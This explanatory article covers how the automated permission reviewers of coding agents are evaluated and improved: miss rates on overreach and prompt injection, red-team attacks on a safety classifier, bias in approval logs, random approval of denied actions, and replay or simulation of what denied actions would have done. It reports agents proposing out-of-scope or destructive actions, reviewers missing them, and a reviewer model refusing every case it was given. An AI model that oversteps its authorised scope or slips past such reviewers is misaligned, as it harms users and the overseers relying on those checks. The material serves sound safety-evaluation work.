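Replaying recorded actions can give a very different result from running the agent again. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The researchers added a statement to each request saying which files or jobs the agent could change, then replayed the recorded actions. The reviewers still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope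 actions. But when the agents repeated the whole tasks with the same statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This experiment changed the request rather than the approval rule, but changing the rule can also affect what an agent proposes.

A developer can measure these effects by randomly assigning whole sessions to the old or new rule and comparing the total harm and finished work in each group.

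### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic used real traffic to measure how often their automated reviewers interrupt useful work, and mostly synthetic cases to measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| OpenAI: synthetic overreach | 90.3% caught |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack the agent) | 99.3% caught |
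| Anthropic: 10,000 real calls | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic: 52 real overreaching actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks work that users accept. It doesn't measure safety, because the sample left out requests that users had denied, and users may have approved some dangerous ones. The reviewer may also have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%. OpenAI also reports that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, but most of those stayed in the sandbox, so the reviewer didn't check them.

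Anthropic's 0.4% estimate has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points either way. It applies to Anthropic's own employees, whose work and habits may differ from those of other users.

The 17% miss rate matters more for safety, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Because every case came from a denial or a later flag, the set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same things as people, its true miss rate is higher.

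Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce because an agent has to attempt one and someone has to notice. If one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 100 examples requires reviewing about 100,000 actions. At the review rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent would have to attempt about 1.4 million actions in all. Trębacz and colleagues say they used synthetic cases because internal traffic contains too few of these dangerous situations.

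Synthetic cases are good for comparing versions of a reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On new attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped. But Anthropic warns that the final miss rate of 7% across all of Apollo's attacks doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

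Synthetic cases can also leave out what makes real ones difficult. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwrite its history. A synthetic case in which an agent tries to send passwords to a stranger would not test whether the classifier can judge that kind of consent.

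In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions with the original requests, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. One request was to delete old files, with no mention that only the user's own files counted. These rates therefore measure how often a reviewer approves something the user never ruled out, while the rates of 8% to 26% measure how well it applies a rule it can read.

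Accurate error rates aren't enough to choose between reviewers, because the choice also depends on how common harmful actions are and how much harm they do. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of real overreaching actions. Adding a slower second stage cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If allowing a harmful action is 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, using both stages is better unless more than about 7% of calls are harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the first stage alone is better once more than about one call in 1,300 is harmful.

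### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. The comparison is evidence from real work, but it doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference.

Users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if both kinds of review are equally good. Users may also choose auto mode for longer tasks. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do damage in one session, so the comparison could instead understate the classifier's advantage.

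Counting only flagged sessions is a separate problem, because the safety systems may flag manual and auto-mode sessions at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto-mode sessions would involve serious harm. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions overall, despite the lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged, or how many sessions it compared. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

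The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids self-selection because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, though not in real work. The default changed in August 2026, but customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in to auto mode, so another option is to compare how the rate of harm across all sessions changed on each plan. That comparison would depend less on which mode individual users preferred.

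### Questions to ask about a reported accuracy

- What would a rule that approves everything score? On OpenAI's sample of requests that users had approved, it would score 100%.
- How common are dangerous requests in real use? If 10 in every 10,000 calls are dangerous, Anthropic's error rates imply about 48 blocks, of which 40 would be of harmless calls.
- Which kinds of danger does the figure cover? OpenAI's 99.3% for prompt injections covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, it falls to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases were not serious.
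- What counts as a catch? In another OpenAI test, with a score of 96.1%, a session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if the damage came earlier.
- Does a failure to answer count as a block? When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused to answer all 197 times that a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.
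- Would the same test give the same result again? In that study, Claude Code's usual reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

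## Approving some denied actions on purpose, and what it costs

A developer can approve a small random share of denied actions and observe the results instead of estimating them. Monedo's randomly approved loans, used earlier to test reject inference, came from such a policy. Random approval makes most of the earlier assumptions unnecessary, but some of the actions it lets through will do harm.

### Why the draw has to be random

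Suppose the reviewer in the invented log decides on each deletion as usual, and software then approves one in ten of the denied deletions at random. The selection doesn't depend on the target or anything else the reviewer noticed, so the denied deletions that run are a fair sample of all the denied ones.

Of the 500 denied deletions, about 50 would run, and about 18 of those would do harm. Each of the 50 represents ten denied deletions, while each deletion the reviewer approved represents only itself. The estimated harm rate for all 1,000 deletions is then

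(29 + 18 × 10) / 1,000 = 20.9%

The true rate is 21%, while the estimate from approved deletions alone was 5.8%. The calculation is the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, but the developer knows the probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them. A deletion runs with probability 1 if the reviewer approves it and 0.1 if they deny it, whatever their reasons.

This still assumes that someone notices the harm, that future deletions resemble these, and that reviewers keep deciding as they did before. Reviewers may decide differently once they learn that a "no" isn't always final.

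### The procedure

1. Exclude actions that nobody could undo, actions that a policy forbids, and actions that could hurt people who have no say in the trial.
2. Sort the remaining kinds of action into risk groups, and set each group's probability of approval before the trial starts.
3. Let the reviewer decide first, and draw a random number only after a denial. If the agent repeats the request, reuse the first draw. With a new draw each time, an agent that asked ten times at a 10% probability would get through 65% of the time.
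4. Log the reviewer's decision, the probability, the result of the draw and what finally ran.
5. Limit the damage, for example by making a backup before each deletion and by limiting how many trial actions can be awaiting results at once.
6. Stop according to a rule fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of harms.

The limit on actions awaiting results matters because harm can take time to appear. If a lost file goes unnoticed for three weeks, a trial that approves ten deletions a day will have approved about 200 more before anyone can apply the stopping rule.

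### The price of the deletions

The table shows the standard error and net cost for different probabilities in the invented log. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated harm rate among denied deletions. The true rate is 36.2%. The net cost uses the earlier payoffs of 1 for a harmless action and −10 for a harmful one.

| Share of denied deletions approved | Outcomes | Expected harms | Standard error | Net cost |
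|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 4 | 15 points | 30 |
| 5% | 25 | 9 | 10 points | 75 |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 7 points | 149 |
| 20% | 100 | 36 | 5 points | 298 |

Halving the error takes four times as many outcomes, and so causes four times as many harms. Whether those harms are justified depends on the decision the trial informs. A developer who assumed that all deletions were as safe as the approved ones would approve them automatically and lose 1,310 in every 10,000 requests. A one-time loss of 149 is worth accepting to avoid that mistake. But if the developer intends to leave deletions to a human reviewer whatever the result, the trial causes 18 harms without affecting the decision.

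A stopping rule can greatly reduce the trial's net cost. An automatic rule should deny deletions if more than 12.4% of the denied ones are harmful, because the overall rate is then above the cut-off of 1/11. A trial that stopped at the fifth harm would end after about 14 approvals on average, at a net cost of about 41. If the true rate were only 12.4%, 14 approvals would produce five or more harms just 2% of the time, so stopping there would be fairly convincing evidence that the rate is higher. However, the developer would get a rougher estimate of the harm rate. Dividing harms by approvals would also overstate the rate on average, because the trial always ends on a harm. The developer can correct this by using (k − 1) / (n − 1), where k is the number of harms at which the trial stops and n is the number of approvals.

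### The price of the installs

The reviewer denied all 200 installs from the unfamiliar source, so even a few outcomes would be new information. If a malicious package does 19 times as much harm as a harmless install does good, installs are worth approving when fewer than 5% are harmful. To be 95% confident of that, the developer needs to see 59 harmless installs in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

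At the true harm rate of 1%, these 59 installs would cause about 0.6 harms on average, and approving them would be worth about 47 more than denying them. But the chance that all 59 are harmless is only 55%, so an acceptable source would fail the trial almost half the time.

A developer could instead plan for 93 installs and allow one harm. This gives the same 95% confidence, and a source with a 1% harm rate would pass 76% of the time. But the developer has to choose this plan beforehand. Someone who plans for 59 installs but extends to 93 if one causes harm has a 7.5% chance of passing a source with a 5% harm rate, instead of 5%.

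### A lender and a payments company

A South African lender ran a similar trial in the mid-2000s because its managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many applicants. Loan officers marked each rejected application as either marginal or egregiously uncreditworthy, and for some of the marginal ones a computer then randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject" (Karlan and Zinman 2007, *Expanding Credit Access*). The sample was 787 rejected applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit.

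The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though J-PAL, a poverty research centre, notes that they were substantially less profitable than loans to more creditworthy applicants. The staff had therefore been denying some applications worth approving.

However, the officers made only 53% of the loans the computer selected, partly because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. If they picked the applicants they trusted most, these loans were no longer a random sample of the marginal applications, and their repayment record looks better than the whole group's would have. An approval gate should act on the result of the random draw automatically, without asking the reviewer to reconsider.

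Stripe, a payments company, applied random approval to a classifier's decisions. Manapat explains the method with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A classifier scores a million payments for fraud and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. That implies about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the cut-off. Another 10,000 below it are fraudulent, so the classifier catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

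An analyst can use the same data to test other cut-offs without running another trial. To test a cut-off of 62, the analyst counts the weighted payments above that score.

If every payment that would be denied has the same 5% chance of approval, much of the budget goes to payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lowered the chance of approval as the fraud score rises, approving many payments just above the cut-off and perhaps one in 1,000 or fewer at the top. The drawback is that the weights become more uneven, since a payment approved with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 payments.

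### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied how much a learner needs to explore when it gets feedback only on what it accepts. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, named the problem after someone who must taste or discard each apple and never finds out whether the discarded ones were good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a problem as learnable if the learner's mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

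Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests of many kinds, and all are harmful except those of one unknown kind. If the gate denies every request, and most of them happen to be of the harmless kind, it will make thousands of wrong denials. If it approves one request in 100 at random, it will make at most about 200 mistakes. At most about 100 of these will be approvals of harmful actions, and about 100 will be denials of the harmless kind before a random approval reveals that it is harmless.

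Exploring T requests with probability ε leads to up to about εT harmful approvals and 1/ε wrong denials. The sum is smallest when ε is 1/√T, which is one in 100 here. If a harmful approval counts as ten wrong denials, the best rate falls to about one in 316. This assumes that one result settles whether a kind of action is safe. When results vary, as they do for deletions, the gate needs several.

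Learning doesn't strictly require randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a deterministic learner can learn anything a randomised one can, provided some rule in the set under consideration fits every outcome. A gate could approve every tenth denial, for example. But an agent might predict a fixed schedule. A random draw with a known probability is harder to predict, and it also produces data that can be weighted later.

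In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner picks the next item from a known set, as a developer could do with a backlog of denied requests. A gate can also pass uncertain requests to a person. Yu and Blanchard (2026) study this kind of abstention in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, where an adversary can insert unusual cases among ordinary ones and the learner should abstain only on the inserted cases. They prove that for some problems, every method that keeps its mistakes below the order of T^α must abstain needlessly on the order of T^(1−α) times, for any α between 0 and 1. Their own method does almost as well when it never learns the answers to the cases it passed on.

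### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Many approval rules approve an action if its predicted risk is below a fixed cut-off. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how such a rule can stay wrong no matter how much data it gathers.

Their example is a new bank that profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It knows applicants' credit scores but not how likely applicants with each score are to repay. The bank first lends only to applicants above some starting score, fits a model to 10,000 cases and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. With a starting score of 650 or more, the resulting rule is practically useless, and more data doesn't help. Some lower starting scores lead to nearly optimal rules, but the bank doesn't know in advance which ones.

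Retraining doesn't reliably fix this. Many learning algorithms change a model only where it makes errors on its training data. Rejected applicants never enter that data, so the model makes no visible errors about them, and the next rule rejects them too. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if the first rule is too strict and every update uses such an algorithm, retraining never reaches the best rule.

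They also prove that a randomised rule can avoid the trap if it gives every group of applicants some chance of approval, which is the overlap condition from earlier. The bank can then weight the outcomes and learn rules that come as close as it likes to the best one. It can still approve every applicant it expects to repay, and approve only some of the others at random.

The proof does not establish how much exploration is worthwhile. Wei (2021) addresses this question in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* and criticises the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues for leaving the losses from exploration out of its objective.

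### How lenient to be at the start

Wei begins with a single kind of case, so that nothing distinguishes one request from another. The reward for each decision is

a(y − c)

where a is 1 for approval and 0 for denial, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Here c is the success rate at which approval breaks even, not the cost of a harmful action as before. A success earns 1 − c, a failure loses c, and a denial earns nothing. With the payoffs used for the deletions, c is 10/11, or about 91%.

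A rule that considered only the current request would approve when the estimated success rate is above c. But an approval also produces an outcome that can improve later decisions. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, includes that benefit by calculating the value V of being in each state of knowledge. If the developer's estimate of the success rate is p after n outcomes, then

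V(n, p) = max{ p − c + γ[ pV(n + 1, p⁺) + (1 − p)V(n + 1, p⁻) ], 0 }

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the new estimates after a success and a failure, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression before the comma is the value of approving now and deciding well afterwards, and the 0 is the value of denying from now on. The best rule is to approve as long as the first value is greater than 0.

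The developer can approve a request with less confidence that it is harmless if many more like it will follow. As an extreme case, suppose a new kind of action is either always harmless or always harmful, so that one approval reveals which. For a single request, the developer should be at least 91% sure that the action is harmless before approving it. If 200 more requests of the same kind will follow, a 4.7% chance is enough, because a harmful approval loses 10, while finding that the action is harmless gains 201, or 1 for each request.

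Real outcomes reveal less than that, and each one adds less information than the one before. Wei proves that the approval threshold therefore starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. In an example where c is 0.8, the value after about 100 outcomes is close to what it would be with perfect knowledge.

The best rule can still stop too early. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the gate denies every later request and records no more outcomes, so the estimate never changes. A few unlucky results at the start can therefore rule out a safe kind of action permanently. Wei shows that this happens only because later rewards count for less. If the aim is the average reward over an unlimited future, the loss from another check becomes negligible, and the best policy always keeps some chance of approval. The choice of γ is therefore a judgement about how long the answer will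 stay useful, and a package source that may change owners next year doesn't justify exploring as if the future were unlimited.

When there are several kinds of action, Wei sets a threshold and discounts the future separately for each kind. When there are too many features to do this, a model estimates the success rate, and refitting it on resampled data shows how certain the estimate is. In Wei's experiments, the method with separate thresholds consistently earned more than the alternatives without any tuning.

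### Giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt

Optimistic methods approve a case if it could plausibly be good, and wait for the outcome to correct them. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, designed one for neural networks. In the bank loan problem, a lender decides on applicants one after another and learns only whether the accepted ones repay. The method works in rounds:

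1. Train a model on the accepted cases.
2. From the new cases that the model would reject, pick some at random.
3. Train a copy of the model with those cases added and labelled "good".
4. Accept the new cases that the copy predicts to be good.
5. Record the real outcomes and throw the invented labels away.

One invented label won't change the copy's prediction if the real data contain many similar failures, so the case stays rejected. If there is little evidence either way, the label can change the prediction, and the lender then accepts the case and sees the actual outcome. If the acceptance was wrong, the lender adds the failure to the data, which corrects the model.

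In tests on income data, marketing data and images of digits, the method matched or beat a model that never explores, random exploration and another optimistic method. Among the cases that the ordinary model rejected, the method was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that the method's losses grow only logarithmically, but the proof requires that no case has close to a 50% chance of success and that the distribution of cases doesn't change.

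More exploration doesn't always give better results. Pacchiano and colleagues mention a study of email spam filters in which the original apple-tasting method did worse than a simple rule that never explored on purpose. In their own tests, a failure counts as much against a method as a success counts for it. At an approval gate where a harm counts ten times as much as a success, the copy's prediction would have to meet a much higher threshold before an action was approved.

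Optimistic methods also leave a less useful log. They use a model's predictions to choose cases, so nobody knows the exact probability of accepting a given case. A developer may still prefer them for improving a rule quickly, but an unbiased estimate of the harm rate requires the random draw.

### Hiring as exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the idea on 88,666 job applications to a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. The company interviewed the rest, and only then learned whether they were good enough to hire.

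The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. A supervised model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B(X)

B(X) is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Both models started with applications from 2016 and 2017, then made choices for 2018 and early 2019, updating after every 100 applicants.

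| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points compared with the supervised model, but the exploring model still did far better than the recruiters. It also interviewed many more people from groups the company had rarely hired. Li and colleagues point out that this increase would fade if those applicants proved weaker, because the exploration bonus shrinks as outcomes come in.

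The researchers ran both models on old applications, so neither model chose any real interviewees. They estimated the missing outcomes by weighting, assuming that recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded features. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the people chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which is some evidence for this assumption.

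The replay also limited what the models could learn. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the model received only five outcomes. The study therefore supports exploration as a way to find good candidates whom people overlook, but it can't show how quickly a live system would learn.

A mistake at an approval gate can also do more harm than a wasted interview, which takes up some employees' time. An uncertainty bonus would favour the installs because no approved action resembles them, but it would equally favour a command to wipe a production database if nobody had ever approved one. The exclusions therefore have to be applied before the bonus.

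### Other people may pay for the lesson

The South African lender took the losses on its own experimental loans, and Manapat imagines a risk team giving the model's developers a fixed monthly budget for fraud let through on purpose. When an agent deletes shared data, the files are lost to colleagues who may not know about the trial. The developer gets the data from the trial without bearing that loss, and so has little reason to keep the trial small.

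*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) accepts that randomisation can help people learn better policies, especially where conditions stay fairly stable, and that it can be fair if fairness means giving everyone an equal chance. But it urges strong scepticism about basing automated decisions on randomisation in complex social settings. Kilbertus and colleagues also call fully random decisions unacceptable or unethical in practice, since courts would release defendants by coin flip.

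Not exploring can also harm people. Six to twelve months after the South African trial, applicants whom the computer had marked "approve" were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, though they also reported more stress. They would have missed those benefits if the lender had kept to its old rule. The argument is weaker for agents, because a wrongly denied install usually delays someone by only a few minutes. It justifies a trial with similarly small harms, such as one limited to the developer's own backed-up files, but not one that puts a colleague's work at risk.

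### Some disasters are too rare to sample

Suppose one install in 1,000 steals every password on the machine. A trial of 59 installs would have a 94% chance of including no thefts, which would make the source look safe. If one theft does 1,000 times as much harm as a harmless install does good, the developer needs to know that the rate is below about 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 harmless installs in a row, or 15 logs the size of the invented one with every install approved.

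By then, running the trial amounts to adopting the policy it was meant to test. Random approval is unsuitable for harms this severe, so the procedure excludes irreversible actions at the start. But this exclusion limits what the trial can measure. A trial on deletions with backups measures how often those deletions remove the wrong data, but the rate may not be the same for deletions without backups, since people may back up their most valuable data first.

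Exploring only near the decision boundary, as Stripe mostly does, also reduces the harm. Actions that the gate almost approved are usually the least dangerous of the denied ones, and their outcomes are the most likely to change the rule. But this won't correct a gate that wrongly gives some actions very high risk scores. If a classifier gave installs a very high risk score and approved one in 1,000 of them at random, the developer would get about one outcome for every five logs. The audit described earlier can find such groups, and the developer can then set their approval probability by hand instead of using the score.

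### When a person has said no

Approving loans at random gives applicants what they asked for. It overrides the loan officer, but the officer works for the lender, and the lender chose to run the trial. Users who deny an agent's action, however, often do so for reasons other than danger. An agent that runs the action anyway has acted without permission, even if no harm follows, and the approval gate exists partly to prevent that.

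Karlan and Zinman's lender didn't tell applicants that part of the decision was random. Hiding the randomness keeps people's behaviour natural, but at an approval gate it would mean letting users believe that "Deny" always blocks the action. Users who found out could reasonably stop trusting the prompt.

The objection is weaker when a classifier made the denial and the action is within what the user authorised. Random approval then makes the gate slightly more lenient at times without overruling anyone. The organisation that owns the data should still agree to the trial.

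When people make the denials, the developer needs their consent before randomly choosing which denied actions to run. Asking after each denial would repeat the problem with the loan officers, because users would agree only to the requests they already thought were safe. It would be better for users to agree in advance to a trial that covers named kinds of action and runs denied ones at a stated probability. The results would then apply to the volunteers' work, which may be less risky than the work of people who declined.

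## Learning what a denied action would have done without running it for real

Many of an agent's actions only change files or records, and a developer can try those on a copy. If the trial destroys the copy, nobody loses any work, whereas approving denied actions at random can do real damage. Banks and courts can't run such trials, because they can't copy a loan applicant or a defendant.

No copy of the real system is complete, so the results are only proxies for real outcomes. The options below are ordered by how much of the real system they use, from most to least.

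| Method | What it uses | What it can show | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The real system, without making the change | Which files or records the action would touch | What the change would break |
| Replay on a snapshot | A copy of the files and running programs | Changes, and errors that appear soon afterwards | Outside services, other people's reactions, delayed harm |
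| Simulation by a language model | A description of the tools and their state | A plausible result, even for systems nobody can copy | Side effects, secrets, facts missing from the description |
| Panel | The request and any evidence that comes with it | Whether people expect harm or would object | Facts that no panellist knows |

### Dry runs

Some tools can list the changes they would make without making them. For example, "git clean --dry-run" lists the files that "git clean" would delete. For the deletions in the invented log, a list of files and their owners would reveal the missing target, but not whether a colleague needs one of the files next week. Some actions, such as running a script that downloads and runs more code, have no useful dry run.

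A dry run also describes the system at only one moment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that check whether an agent's change to a database is still safe. When another program altered the record between an early check and the change, unsafe changes went through in 45.5% of trials, as often as with no check. Approving an action because of its dry run is therefore risky, unless the system repeats the check as part of the change.

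### Replay on a snapshot

A developer could replay denied actions like this:

1. Save a snapshot of the system when the agent makes the request.
2. After a denial, run the action in the copy, with real passwords removed and outside connections blocked or faked.
3. List what changed, and run tests to see whether anything broke.
4. Log the result as a replay, separately from real outcomes.

Snapshots can take little time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's sandbox after every tool call, which is also how often a person might have to approve something. It added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. The copy has to include running programs as well as files, because restoring only the files leaves the programs in a state that no longer matches them (*DeltaBox*, 2026).

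Replay could provide the first evidence about the 200 denied installs. The developer can put fake passwords in the copy and watch whether a package tries to read or send them. But a malicious package might wait a week before acting, or do nothing until it can reach its owner's server. Replaying other actions with real passwords could leak them, but a command that has to log in somewhere will fail with fake ones and look harmless.

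Outside services also make replay difficult. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that restoring local files can't unsend a web request, and that undoing the creation of a cloud server takes another request to the cloud provider. A replay therefore needs a fake version of each service. It also has to run long enough to show delayed effects. *SetupX* (2026), which studies agents that set up software, describes repairs that seem to work and then cause a conflict several steps later.

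Replaying an action in a mock-up instead of a true copy of the environment can make a harmful action look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process, and later replayed the models' tool calls in a mock company. A judge model had labelled 14,499 responses as carrying out the request, but only 74% of those changed anything in the mock company. One model tried to filter out poorer candidates using field names that the mock database didn't have, so the replay excluded nobody, though the same call might work on another database. The mock tool for deleting files, on the other hand, recorded a deletion even if the file didn't exist. Assuming the judge was right, a developer who labelled every replay that changed nothing "harmless" would mislabel about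 a quarter of these responses.

Replay can also measure wrong denials, which an approval log can't. Zheng and colleagues scripted cases in which something changed after the agent had made its plan, but the action was still safe. A rule that blocked an action after any change in the system blocked all of these safe actions. A rule that blocked an action only after changes to the same record blocked 80% of them, and one that rechecked the safety conditions blocked none. This last rule also stopped every danger its conditions covered, but it let through all five extra dangers the conditions didn't cover.

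Running these tests on a real database exposed a fault that the simulator had missed. One rule relied on a version number supplied by the agent, and some models often wrote the wrong number. Across the recorded proposals from three models, this rule allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions.

### Simulated tools and simulated people

A language model can imitate the responses of systems that outsiders can't copy, such as a payment company's. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent try its tool calls in a simulated environment before using the real tools. A developer could run denied actions through a similar simulator.

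Models that simulate tool calls are weakest at predicting changes to a system's state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of a small system, a tool's code and a call to that tool. It then compared their predictions of the tool's response and the system's new state with a real run. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. They often left out side effects.

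That test was strict, since a single wrong timestamp counted as a failure, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Newer or slower models may do better. More worryingly, the simulated response often looked right when the predicted state was wrong, so a developer who read only the response would often have missed the error. For four of the models, when a call changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, the response was still exactly correct in 50% to 64% of cases.

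ToolEmu, an earlier system, used GPT-4 to simulate tools in 144 test cases. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human evaluators judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real-world risks, and a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. The 68.8% figure measures false alarms, but not how many real dangers the simulation missed.

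A fair test of a simulator starts it and the real tool from the same state and compares their responses. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them successful. Its simulated tools, written as code, gave responses roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline that returned generic error messages. A developer can run the same test on approved actions if the log includes the state before each one.

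A simulator can be good for training agents even if it predicts outcomes badly. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) explains that an agent can learn to use a weather tool even if the simulated weather is wrong, because it only has to learn to ask for the right city and date and read the answer. But to decide whether a deletion would have done harm, the developer needs to know what was actually in the directory.

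Other people's reactions are also hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users pushed back less when something went wrong and often gave more favourable ratings. A simulated colleague might therefore not complain about a lost file when a real one would.

### Asking people about behaviour that never happened

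A panel of people or models can also judge what a denied action would have done. The same review of safety benchmarks reports that a system for judging agents' plans before they run missed about one unsafe plan in six (83% recall).

A panel can agree and still be wrong, just as two human reviewers can. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a model judge in "substantial agreement" with people can still produce a false but statistically significant result.

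Researchers tried asking about hypothetical behaviour before today's agents existed. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, wanted an agent to learn about danger without experiencing it. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

1. Train a model on recorded behaviour to predict what each action leads to.
2. Use it to invent behaviour of four kinds: behaviour that the reward model is unsure about, rates highly, rates badly or has seen nothing like.
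3. Ask the user to label each step good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model and repeat until the user is satisfied, then let the agent act.

Each invented behaviour τ is chosen to maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the question would be and p(τ) how realistic the behaviour is. A small λ allows strange but informative questions, and a large one keeps them realistic. The best setting varied. In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best, while a navigation task required unrealistic ones.

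In that navigation task, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start near it. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on labels for behaviour that had actually happened never learned about the trap, and failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated and always gave the correct label.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tried the same idea with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena with a cliff edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena safely, which was enough to train a model to generate video of what would happen next. Another 10 hours of feedback on the generated clips trained the reward model. The process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all the falls during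 training were contractors' mistakes. But the agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard one collected all three.

The method assumes that people can recognise danger when they see it, such as a cliff edge in a video. They can't see the danger of deleting a shared directory from the command alone, so a panel should also see the list of files from a dry run or the results of a replay. Rahtz and colleagues also relied partly on near misses, which some tasks lack. In their example, a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, and one slip turns a safe situation into an unsafe one. Many commands can also cause harm without a near miss first.

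### Following up after a denial

A developer can sometimes learn what a denied action would have done by watching what happens after the denial. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* tracked token prices after each of 2,997 rejections by a trading program. The later price only approximates what a trade would have earned, because buying the token would have moved its price and the order might not have gone through.

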